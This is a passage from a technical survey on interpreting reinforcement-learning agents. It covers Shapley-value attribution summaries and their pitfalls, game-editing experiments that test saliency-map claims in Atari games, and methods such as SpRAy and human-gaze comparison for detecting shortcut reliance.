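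A smaller example shows how this can happen. A car spends equal time in lanes 1 to 4, and a roadside lamp is off in odd lanes and on in even ones. The controller's braking probability is 1/3 in lanes 1 and 2 and 2/3 in lanes 3 and 4. The marginal method also runs the controller with the lamp reversed, which never happens on the road:

| Lane | Braking with the lamp as the car meets it | Braking with the lamp reversed | Average of the two |
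|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The average braking probability is ½ with no features known, and still ½ with only the lamp known. In lane 1, revealing the lane first raises it from ½ to 2/3, while revealing the lane after the lamp lowers it from ½ to 1/3. These changes cancel, so the lane's attribution is 0. They also cancel in the other three lanes. The lamp's attribution is −1/6 or +1/6. The mean absolute attributions are therefore 0 for the lane and 1/6 for the lamp, even though on the road braking depends on the lane and the lamp gives no information about braking. The conditional method gets this case right, attributing 0 to the lamp and ±1/6 to the lane.

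Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the marginal method by averaging over more states. Before computing attributions, they shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its own distribution but becomes independent of the others. In the example, this produces all eight combinations of lane and lamp, and the lane's mean absolute value rises to 1/6. They prove that a feature's value is zero at every combination exactly when the function ignores that feature across all of them.

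Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a bound for attributions that are small but not zero. If the output lies between 0 and 1, as an action probability does, and a feature's mean absolute attribution on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the original with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. This bound is weak for controllers with many features. A constant guess of ½ already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 16 features the bound adds nothing unless ε is below about 0.001. The error is also averaged over shuffled states, so it could be concentrated in the few feature combinations that the controller visits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend the method as a first choice for removing features, but offer it as a correction for people who already remove features this way.

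### Other ways to summarise

Some summaries keep the direction of a feature's effect, and others don't use attributions. The table shows several of these summaries for the controller that steers right when two signs match and for the one that follows the opponent's paddle.

| Summary | Matching signs: x₁ | Paddle follower: paddle | Paddle follower: ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
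| Mean absolute value, marginal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Partial dependence, change from low to high | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects, change from low to high | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE with squared error, conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A *scatter plot* shows one dot per state, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical. When position was the only feature, controllers A and B had the same attribution at 0.1. Across the whole lane, A's dots form a triangle that peaks at 0.3 and B's form one that peaks at −0.1, so the full plots distinguish the two controllers. With several features, the plot doesn't show which other feature is involved in an interaction. In the matching-signs example, there are dots at +0.25 and −0.25 at both values of x₁. This spread suggests that another feature matters, and colouring the dots by x₂ would show the rule, if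 the researcher thinks to try x₂.

*Partial dependence* uses the network's outputs directly. The researcher sets one feature to a chosen value in every recorded state, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The curve is easy to read, but the averaging hides interactions and includes impossible states. In the lamp example, the curve falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as the lane number rises, even though braking on the road becomes more likely.

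*Accumulated local effects* limit this problem by moving a feature only a short distance. The researcher divides the feature's range into windows, moves each state's value to each edge of its window in turn, averages the change in output between the edges, and adds up these averages from one window to the next. If the ball's height closely tracked the paddle's, this would test states where the two are slightly apart instead of at opposite ends of the screen. Narrow windows contain few states, but widening them brings back the impossible combinations. The method doesn't solve the problem for the lamp, because moving a car from lane 2 to lane 3 without changing the lamp always creates a combination that never occurs, and the curve again falls at that step. Interactions also cancel, so x₁ gets a flat line in the matching-signs example.

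*SAGE*, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, measures how much each feature improves predictions. As Beechey and colleagues describe it, the method divides the change in the model's average error among the features as they become known. A controller's states usually have no correct answers attached, but a researcher can use the network's own action probabilities as the target. For the controller that steers right when the signs match, the mean squared error is 0.25 with no features or one feature known and 0 with both, so each feature receives half of the reduction. Conditional values can't cancel here because further information never increases the average squared error of the best estimate. However, SAGE doesn't show the direction of the effect, and it gives the same figures for the controller that steers right when the signs differ.

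The attribution for whichever action the controller takes can also be averaged. In the road-sign example, this attribution is +0.25 for each feature at both junctions, so the average is 0.25. Proposition 45 doesn't apply because the explained action changes from state to state. With conditional values, this average equals the reduction in squared error that SAGE measures, summed over the actions, so it also shows how informative a feature is but not what the controller does in response to it.

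*Clustering* groups states with similar attributions. For matching signs it finds two groups, one for each action. The group for steering right combines states where both features are +1 with states where both are −1, so a reader still needs the feature values to find the rule. A cluster can also contain states where the controller takes different actions. Attributions for one action add up to its probability minus a constant, so probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 may have very similar attributions. *ReShap* raises a related concern about SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025), which infers action labels from distances between Shapley values. These labels may differ from the actions the policy takes, so *ReShap* records the actions directly.

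All of these summaries discard the order of events. Saulières describes work on machine control that instead plots each feature's SHAP value as a curve over one episode. Such a plot can show that a feature matters only near the end of a manoeuvre. However, it covers only one episode, and averaging the curves from several episodes blurs them unless the manoeuvres happen at the same time in each.

### Which states to average over

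Beechey and colleagues suggest that distributions other than the visited one may give useful averages, such as distributions concentrated on important states or on states that share a feature value. The efficiency condition makes these averages easier to interpret because it fixes their sum. If a car brakes in 2% of all visited states and in 90% of those with a pedestrian ahead, the features' average attributions over the pedestrian states add up to 0.88, the difference between the two rates. These attributions explain why the car brakes more often in the pedestrian states than in visited states overall, so a report of such an average needs to name both sets of states.

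Averages over all visited states give little weight to rare situations, even when these matter most. Suppose a controller brakes whenever a pedestrian is present, which is true of 1 state in 10,000. The pedestrian feature receives 0.9999 in that state and −0.0001 in the others, for a mean absolute value of about 0.0002. A feature that shifts the braking probability by 0.01 either way in ordinary driving would score 50 times as high. Using the maximum instead of the mean would give the pedestrian feature a high score, but it would do the same for any feature with a large attribution in a single unusual state. It would also work only if the sample included a pedestrian, and a random sample of 1,000 states would contain none about 90% of the time.

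Run length has a similar effect. If 10% of runs end in a crash after 50 steps and the rest last 1,000 steps, crash runs supply only 0.55% of the recorded states. A researcher who wants to know what precedes a crash should average within each run first, or treat the crash runs separately.

Successive states also resemble one another, so 1,000 states from one run provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. If the correlation between an attribution and its value one step earlier is ρ, and it fades geometrically over further steps, n states estimate a mean about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, 1,000 states are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, and an error bar calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about 14 times too narrow. The simplest remedy is to compute one summary per run and treat each run as one observation. The 1,000 episodes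 in *ReShap* would allow this, but a single long recording would not.

### Computing thousands of Shapley values

On the small Minesweeper board, one exact explanation requires about 11.5 billion terms, because each of the 65,536 feature subsets needs an average over the state space. Summarising explanations over 10,000 states multiplies this work unless the calculations share results.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* presents FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to produce the attributions for any state. For explanations of behaviour, one network estimates vₛ(C). It receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probability. States that look identical after masking can have different probabilities, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is exactly vₛ(C). Another network outputs one number φ̂ᵢ per feature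 and learns to minimise

[ vₛ(C) − vₛ(∅) − Σ over i in C of φ̂ᵢ(s) ]²

averaged over visited states, actions and random subsets C. A final correction divides any remaining discrepancy equally among the features, so that they add up as efficiency requires. The paper proves that this recovers the exact Shapley values for visited states if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

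Its accuracy tests use small games for which exact values are available. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error for outcome explanations fell below 0.01, so the typical error was below 0.1 and may have been much smaller. Errors in the estimates of vₛ(C) also carried over into the attributions.

Training also worked on much larger versions of Mastermind, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The attribution network needed 700,000 to 800,000 updates for each version, with no clear increase as the game grew. But nobody can compute the exact values for these games. The low training error shows that the attributions fit the other network's estimates, which may be wrong.

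Sampling can replace the network that estimates vₛ(C). At each update, the program draws one visited state that matches s on the features in C and uses the policy's action probability there. Single draws are noisy, but their average is correct. In the small Mastermind game, this halved total training time and matched the accuracy obtained with exact values of vₛ(C). The method needs matching states, which become harder to find as features are added or take continuous values. The paper names sparse coverage of continuous states as an open problem for its approach in general.

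If the policy can't generate new runs, FastSVERL can use states that earlier versions of the policy visited. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the current policy is more likely to take. This reduced the error in the small game, but the results were still less accurate than those from the current policy's own runs.

Random approximation errors tend to cancel in a signed mean but not in a mean of absolute values. If a feature's true attribution is zero everywhere and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute value will be about 0.08, however many states the researcher adds. Proposition 45 provides a partial check, because exact conditional values for a fixed action must average to zero over the visited distribution. A clearly non-zero average in a large sample from that distribution therefore reveals a systematic error, but the check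 cannot detect errors that cancel across states.

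## Experiments that change the game to test a saliency map

If two features always vary together in recordings of a controller's runs, the recordings can't show which one affects its actions. A researcher who can change the game can separate their effects by doing so and watching how the controller responds. Such experiments can also test what people infer from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen made an early systematic attempt at this in 2020, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

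### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated a bright region as the place the agent was focusing on. In 40 of the claims (87%), the papers also inferred something about what the agent had learned, but they gave more direct evidence for only three of the 46 (7%).

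Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made two of the three claims. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) watched several runs and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

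Other claims were hard to test. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could refute this. A weaker claim, that the agent treats divers as enemies, seems testable. If it is true, replacing the diver with an enemy should not change what the agent does.

The survey covers work up to 2019, so its percentages describe the habits of that period.

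### Changing pixels and changing the game

Blurring the ball on the screen changes the image the network receives but not the game's internal record of positions, bricks and points. The game itself would never draw such an image. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a *distortion* and distinguish it from two kinds of change to the game itself.

A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game's state but not the concept under study. Mirroring the whole Breakout screen does this, because the ball, paddle and bricks stay in the same arrangement. A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept as well. If a researcher moves the player to study one enemy, the distances to all the other enemies change too, and any of those changes could explain the result.

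They also propose a standard form for claims: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part needs its own evidence. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

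They tested three such claims in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state a researcher can set directly. They trained agents with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, and computed saliency from gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. If the ball gets through a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, it can destroy many bricks from behind. In the original frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel.

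Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The bright pattern did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways in steps, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the pattern still was not preserved. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the popular hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

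The mirrored map shows that the network is not symmetric. If the network treated left and right alike, mirroring the whole screen would swap its scores for moving left and moving right. The blur method adds up squared changes over all actions, so the swap would not change the sum, and the new map would be an exact mirror image of the old one.

But an agent with an asymmetric network can still aim at tunnels on both sides. Suppose the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, and every action scores 0 except the one that sends the ball at the tunnel. In the original frame that action scores 2, and blurring the tunnel lowers it to −1. In the mirrored frame it scores 0.5, and blurring lowers it to −0.5. The agent aims at the tunnel in both frames and would do something else if the tunnel were blurred. Yet the saliency falls from ½ × 3² = 4.5 in the original frame to ½ × 1² = 0.5 in the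 mirrored one.

Mirroring only the bricks gives even weaker evidence. The ball and paddle stay where they were, so the tunnel is now in a different direction, and even an agent that aims at every tunnel might not be able to hit the ball into it.

The experiment undermines the inference from one bright tunnel to a general rule, because anyone who had made it would have expected the second tunnel to light up too. It does not test the last part of the claim, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. A direct test would continue the game many times from each altered frame, both with the tunnel open and with it filled in, and count how often the ball reached that spot. If the agent aimed only at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them, the claim would explain its ordinary games well but would not reliably predict its play in others.

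### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding five enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent may use the score to track its progress along a memorised route, which would work because the game is deterministic.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps of play, averaging over 50 samples:

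| Change to the displayed score | Details |
|---|---|
| Repeated reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Jumps to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Falling | Starts at 3,000 and drops by 1 to 20 at every step |

All four changes altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early, and the agent clearly played worse when the score jumped about. However, the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

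The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27 for the object-masking method. The article's text describes all but one of them as statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant according to the p-values in its appendix. Those p-values are consistent with treating 1,000 time steps as independent observations, which overstates the evidence. The conclusion still holds despite the reporting error, because even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance.

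This case supports saliency maps more than the tunnel case does. The map showed that the score affected the network's output, and changing the score did change how the agent played. The map did not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would make it play worse.

The other Amidar claim was that enemies seemed to become more salient when they came close to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again.

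For the object-masking method, the correlations in ordinary play ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero. The article reports no correlation for the blur method either, but its figures for ordinary play show a weak negative correlation for every enemy, between −0.19 and −0.32, meaning that closer enemies were somewhat more salient. After the researchers moved the enemies, a detectable negative correlation remained for only one of the five.

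The people watching the maps may therefore have seen a real pattern but been wrong about its cause. Enemies that come close could be salient because of something else about those situations. The evidence against a direct effect of distance is limited, though. For one enemy, the reported figures imply only about 115 altered positions, too few to rule out a weak effect. As with the tunnel, the experiment did not test whether the agent avoids collisions, which was the behaviour claimed.

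### Pong agents that follow the other paddle

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from saliency videos that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, but they did not show it playing any other opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports such a test with different agents and a custom version of Pong. The training opponent always tracked the ball, and after about 6,000 training iterations the agents frequently reached the winning score of 21 points. Against a human, or a program that tracked the ball only some of the time, they did no better than random actions. The paper suggests that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. But a new opponent also returns the ball differently, so the test did not isolate the effect of that clue.

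Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same dependence with a different method and described it as previously unknown. They built agents whose decisions a person can read. One part of the program lists the objects on the screen, another computes relations such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree uses these to choose the action. In one Pong position, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

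The opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore play well by tracking either one. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

They then hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track in Pong.

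Hiding the opponent's paddle creates a screen that the network never saw in training, which could itself disrupt its play. Another variant avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible but freezing it after the opponent returns the ball. The ball's path towards the agent is unchanged, so if the agent now misses, the cause must be the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for this variant, on Pong's scale of −21 to 21. An agent trained with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, fell from 19 to −15, and one trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, fell from 18 to −15. A third, trained with IMPALA and a more elaborate network, fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. Following the opponent's paddle is therefore common among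 Pong agents but not universal.

The frozen-paddle experiment refutes the claim that the DQN and PPO agents simply track the ball. They may still use the ball, because an agent that combined its position with that of the opponent's paddle would also make mistakes when the two disagreed. The saliency maps may have been correct to mark the ball as important, and the mistake may lie in reading a bright ball as evidence of ball-tracking. Recording where the agent moves its own paddle would be more informative than the final score. An agent that copies the opponent should stay near the height of the frozen paddle, while one that combines the two positions should end up between that height and the ball's.

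Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their readable agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as its score of 17.2 with the opponent included, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. So an agent doesn't need to rely on the other paddle to play this well.

### Editing the state of a game

These experiments need a simulator whose state the researcher can edit. ToyBox provides one by rewriting the games. The code of the original Atari games is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues instead edit the emulated console's memory while the game is running. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's height to its previous value. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 such variations.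 *JAXtari* (2026) presents a newer Atari-style simulator designed to be easier to modify.

Without an editable simulator, a researcher can still alter a recorded image or sensor reading and check which action the network outputs. Atrey and colleagues note that the tunnel test could be done this way, although it would be more tedious. This approach can show whether the agent's next action changes, but not how the outcome would change, because the recording only covers what followed the agent's original actions. Networks with memory are harder to test even in a simulator, because after repeated changes the network's output may depend on information stored from earlier ones.

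### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to test agents in 17 games with about 30 variations, most of which should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent does worse in an easier game, greater difficulty can't be the explanation. The table gives scores in the original game and then in the altered one, each averaged over the middle half of the runs:

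| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. IMPALA's score shows that the chicken can get past the stationary cars, but the DQN agent made no crossings in a typical run. This suggests that the DQN agent had not simply learned to go when the way is clear.

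To check that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and gave each one game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original for 15 minutes and then a variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in one, and fell notably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten of the same 15 variations. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they always played the variation last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents could not.

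Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops in score as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence for a particular shortcut is good in Pong. In other games, a lower score shows that the policy depends on something the researchers changed, but not what the agent was using or why. Moving the shields by three pixels lowered the DQN agent's score by almost nine-tenths, and the experiment doesn't identify a misleading clue that would explain the drop.

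In Kangaroo, the fault is in the reward rather than in how the agents interpret the screen. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points and that ordinary agents learn to do this on the bottom floor. Removing the monkeys removes those points, and the agents' near-zero scores suggest that they never learned to rescue the joey. This counts against describing them as trying to save it.

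Altered games have since become a more routine test of generalisation. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains agents on 13 original Atari games and evaluates them on HackAtari variations.

### Searching for reliance on the wrong feature

The Pong experiments began with a suspicion about the opponent's paddle. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, try to find such dependencies systematically, for controllers with named features. Their method has four steps:

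1. It selects *critical states*, where the estimated future reward is higher than in any state the agent could reach with its next action. These tend to be moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
2. It trains a network that can play with different sets of features hidden, which in effect provides a separate policy for each set.
3. It starts the environment in each critical state with one feature forced to a new value, and keeps the versions that the agent has rarely or never seen.
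4. It runs the original policy and the alternatives for a few steps. If the original does much worse than a policy that ignores some feature, the method flags the state.

Changing a feature can make a task impossible, which is also a problem for the altered Atari games. The comparison in the last step deals with this. If the task is impossible, every policy fails and the method flags nothing. If a policy without access to the feature succeeds, the task was possible and the original policy probably failed because it relied on that feature.

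Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a version of Taxi, the grid problem that Elashkin and Grumberg also used. They added a passenger description that normally correlates with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the policy would learn to use the description instead. The method found 16 critical states and created about nine altered versions of each. It flagged four states, all at drop-off, one for each possible destination. It did not flag the pickups, where the destination makes no difference.

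In a second test, they trained a car to follow the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the light is red but the vehicle in front drives on. A car that follows the vehicle runs the light, whereas a policy that ignores the vehicle's movements stops. But when the light is green, the car has to track the vehicle to avoid hitting it. The same feature can therefore be misleading in one state and essential in another, which a single ranking of features for the whole policy would hide. When the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested features in the flagged situations, the method flagged nothing.

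The researchers planted the faults in these demonstrations themselves, so the results do not show how well the method finds unknown faults. People also chose which feature sets to try, 4 of 32 for the taxi and 3 of 64 for the car, and examined the flagged cases by hand to decide where the policy should use different features.

A more basic limitation is that the method's critical states would exclude the example Gajcin and Dusparic use to motivate them, a self-driving car that reacts wrongly when it is about to crash. The method examines only local maxima, and this state would not be one, because the car can expect little reward and could usually improve its prospects by braking.

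## Experiments that aggregate saliency maps over many states and training runs

Researchers had to suspect that the Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle before they could test this by freezing the paddle. They often form such suspicions by viewing saliency maps one at a time, which is slow and depends on the frames they happen to look at. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead collected the maps for a whole dataset and used a program to sort them. The title refers to models that reach the right answer from the wrong cue, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.

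### Sorting heatmaps into groups

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that works backwards through the network. It starts with the output score, divides it among the neurons that feed the output in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. In general, neuron i receives

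Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and m runs over all the neurons that feed j. The pixel scores add up to the output itself and not to its difference from an average, so their signed averages need not cancel as those of Shapley values do. For Atari networks, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a version that counts only positive contributions. An object's score then shows how strongly it supports the output, but never that it counts against it.

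Their procedure for sorting the maps, *spectral relevance analysis* or SpRAy, has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps and bring them to the same shape.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside and few between.
4. Check the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

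Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. For a classifier built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, the horse maps fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted a copyright tag that appears near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. This reliance on the tag was not apparent from the test scores, since the classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network whose maps highlighted the animal and its rider.

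SpRAy also found a fault in that neural network. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and in one group of aeroplane heatmaps the relevance was on those strips. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. The researchers had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

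A person still has to interpret the groups. Two of the four horse groups concern the same tag, which resizing puts in different places in upright and wide pictures. A game agent with one habit on both sides of the screen could likewise produce two groups. Averaging the heatmaps has the opposite problem, because it merges different habits. Some heatmaps for ship pictures highlight the wheelhouse, others the sails or the bow, and their average highlights the middle of the picture.

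### The Breakout tunnel in 1,200 networks

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tracked how relevance changed during training. They trained a DQN-type network on Breakout six times, each time for 200 rounds of 100,000 updates, and saved a copy after each round. They then showed all 1,200 copies the same 1,000 frames, half from early and half from late in a game played by a fully trained network. If the frames had come from each copy's own games, the copies from early in training would have had no tunnels to measure.

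For each frame, they computed an object's relative relevance:

r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

A value of 5 means the object's pixels receive five times as much relevance as an average pixel. Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and relevance on the paddle followed a few rounds later. The networks began trying to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall after about 40 rounds. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise at around the same time and levelled off at about round 80.

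The network's design affected when objects gained relevance and how much they gained. With one convolutional layer fewer, the relevance of the ball and paddle rose about five rounds later, but the tunnel ended up with more relevance. With one fully connected layer instead of two, the ball and paddle gained relevance very early, but the tunnel never gained any. That network returned only three out of four balls.

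Lapuschkin and colleagues take the rising curve as a sign of unfolding strategic behaviour. The networks' play supports this, but the curve alone supports only a weaker claim. The relevance explains the network's estimate of future reward for its preferred action, and they also found that the estimates for all actions are nearly equal except when a falling ball approaches the paddle. Most of the relevance therefore explains why the position is good, and much less explains why one action is better than the others. The same confusion arose in chess with White's queen. An open tunnel is likely to bring points whatever the agent does next, so a network could assign it a high value without aiming at it.

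The result also depends on the saliency method. Gradient maps for the same networks gave the tunnel no weight at any stage of training. The researchers also measured the left and right columns of bricks together, so their curve could not have shown the asymmetry that Atrey and colleagues later found by mirroring the screen.

### Comparing agents with human gaze

An average over objects needs a standard for which objects should matter. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used the recorded eye movements of expert players in slowed-down Atari games. They trained a network to predict where these players would look, because agents get into situations that good players avoid, leaving no gaze recordings to compare against. On held-out frames, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with the players' actual gaze.

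They trained PPO agents on six games, sampled 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play, and made saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. Agents trained from five different random starting points gave very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. This suggests that the maps reflect the game and the training method more than chance differences between runs.

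Two measures compare an agent's map P with the human map Q. Correlation treats all mismatches alike, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, essentially Σ Q log(Q/P), becomes large when the agent's map is faint where people look. Guo and colleagues include the divergence because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so a bright spot in the agent's map where people don't look need not be an error.

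The maps' correlation with human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. Even the untrained maps correlated with gaze because untrained networks respond to conspicuous shapes. Over the course of training, this similarity to human gaze had an average correlation of 0.813 with game score. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this figure alone is weak evidence that human-like saliency goes with good play. Comparing finished agents trained with other learning algorithms avoids this problem, and the correlation between gaze similarity and score was still 0.631 across five games.

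Guo and colleagues also changed the *discount factor*, which sets how much a delayed reward counts. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and with 0.9999 it counts almost fully. The maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. In Breakout, they highlighted mainly the ball at 0.9 and the display of remaining lives at 0.9999. In Seaquest, agents with a factor of 0.9 scored 15% more than those with the usual 0.99. The maps for the 0.99 agents also highlighted the oxygen bar when an enemy was approaching.

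Guo and colleagues also use the comparison to diagnose failures. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game known to be hard for learning agents, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than usual, and they infer that the agents failed to detect what mattered. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, and they infer that the agents detected the danger but chose bad actions.

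The second inference is doubtful. An enemy is usually right beside the player just before a death, which would draw both human gaze and blur saliency to the same spot however the agent uses that information. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle also had human-looking saliency maps that highlighted the ball brightly. Guo and colleagues recommend using such maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by manipulating the game.

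### The hierarchical attention profile

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) builds such tests into its method, partly because earlier researchers had tested so few of their claims about saliency maps. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, after a workshop paper, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, presented an early version of its Pong experiment. Beylier and colleagues use "attention" to mean the relevance that falls on an object, not the attention mechanism built into some networks.

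Their method has five parts:

1. **A profile.** It summarises how much relevance each object receives over a set of states.
2. **Tracking.** The researchers compute the profile again and again during training.
3. **Controlled comparison.** They vary the learning algorithm, the reward or the environment, and compare groups of agents.
4. **A behavioural test.** They check whether agents with different profiles also behave differently.
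5. **Replication.** They repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods.

The *hierarchical attention profile*, or h-profile, applies LRP twice. The first pass goes from the output to the last hidden layer and gives each neuron k a relevance Rₖ(x) in state x. The researchers keep the smallest set S of neurons that covers at least 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each of these neurons and goes down to the input, where they add up the relevance of all pixels that belong to object oⱼ. This sum is Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x). The profile is the average over the set of states X:

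h(oⱼ) = (1/|X|) Σ over x in X of Σ over k in S of Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

In an example with one state and two neurons, the neurons have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3. If the ball receives a fraction 0.5 of the first neuron's relevance and 0.1 of the second's, its value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. For inputs other than images, an object can be a joint angle or a whole sensory channel.

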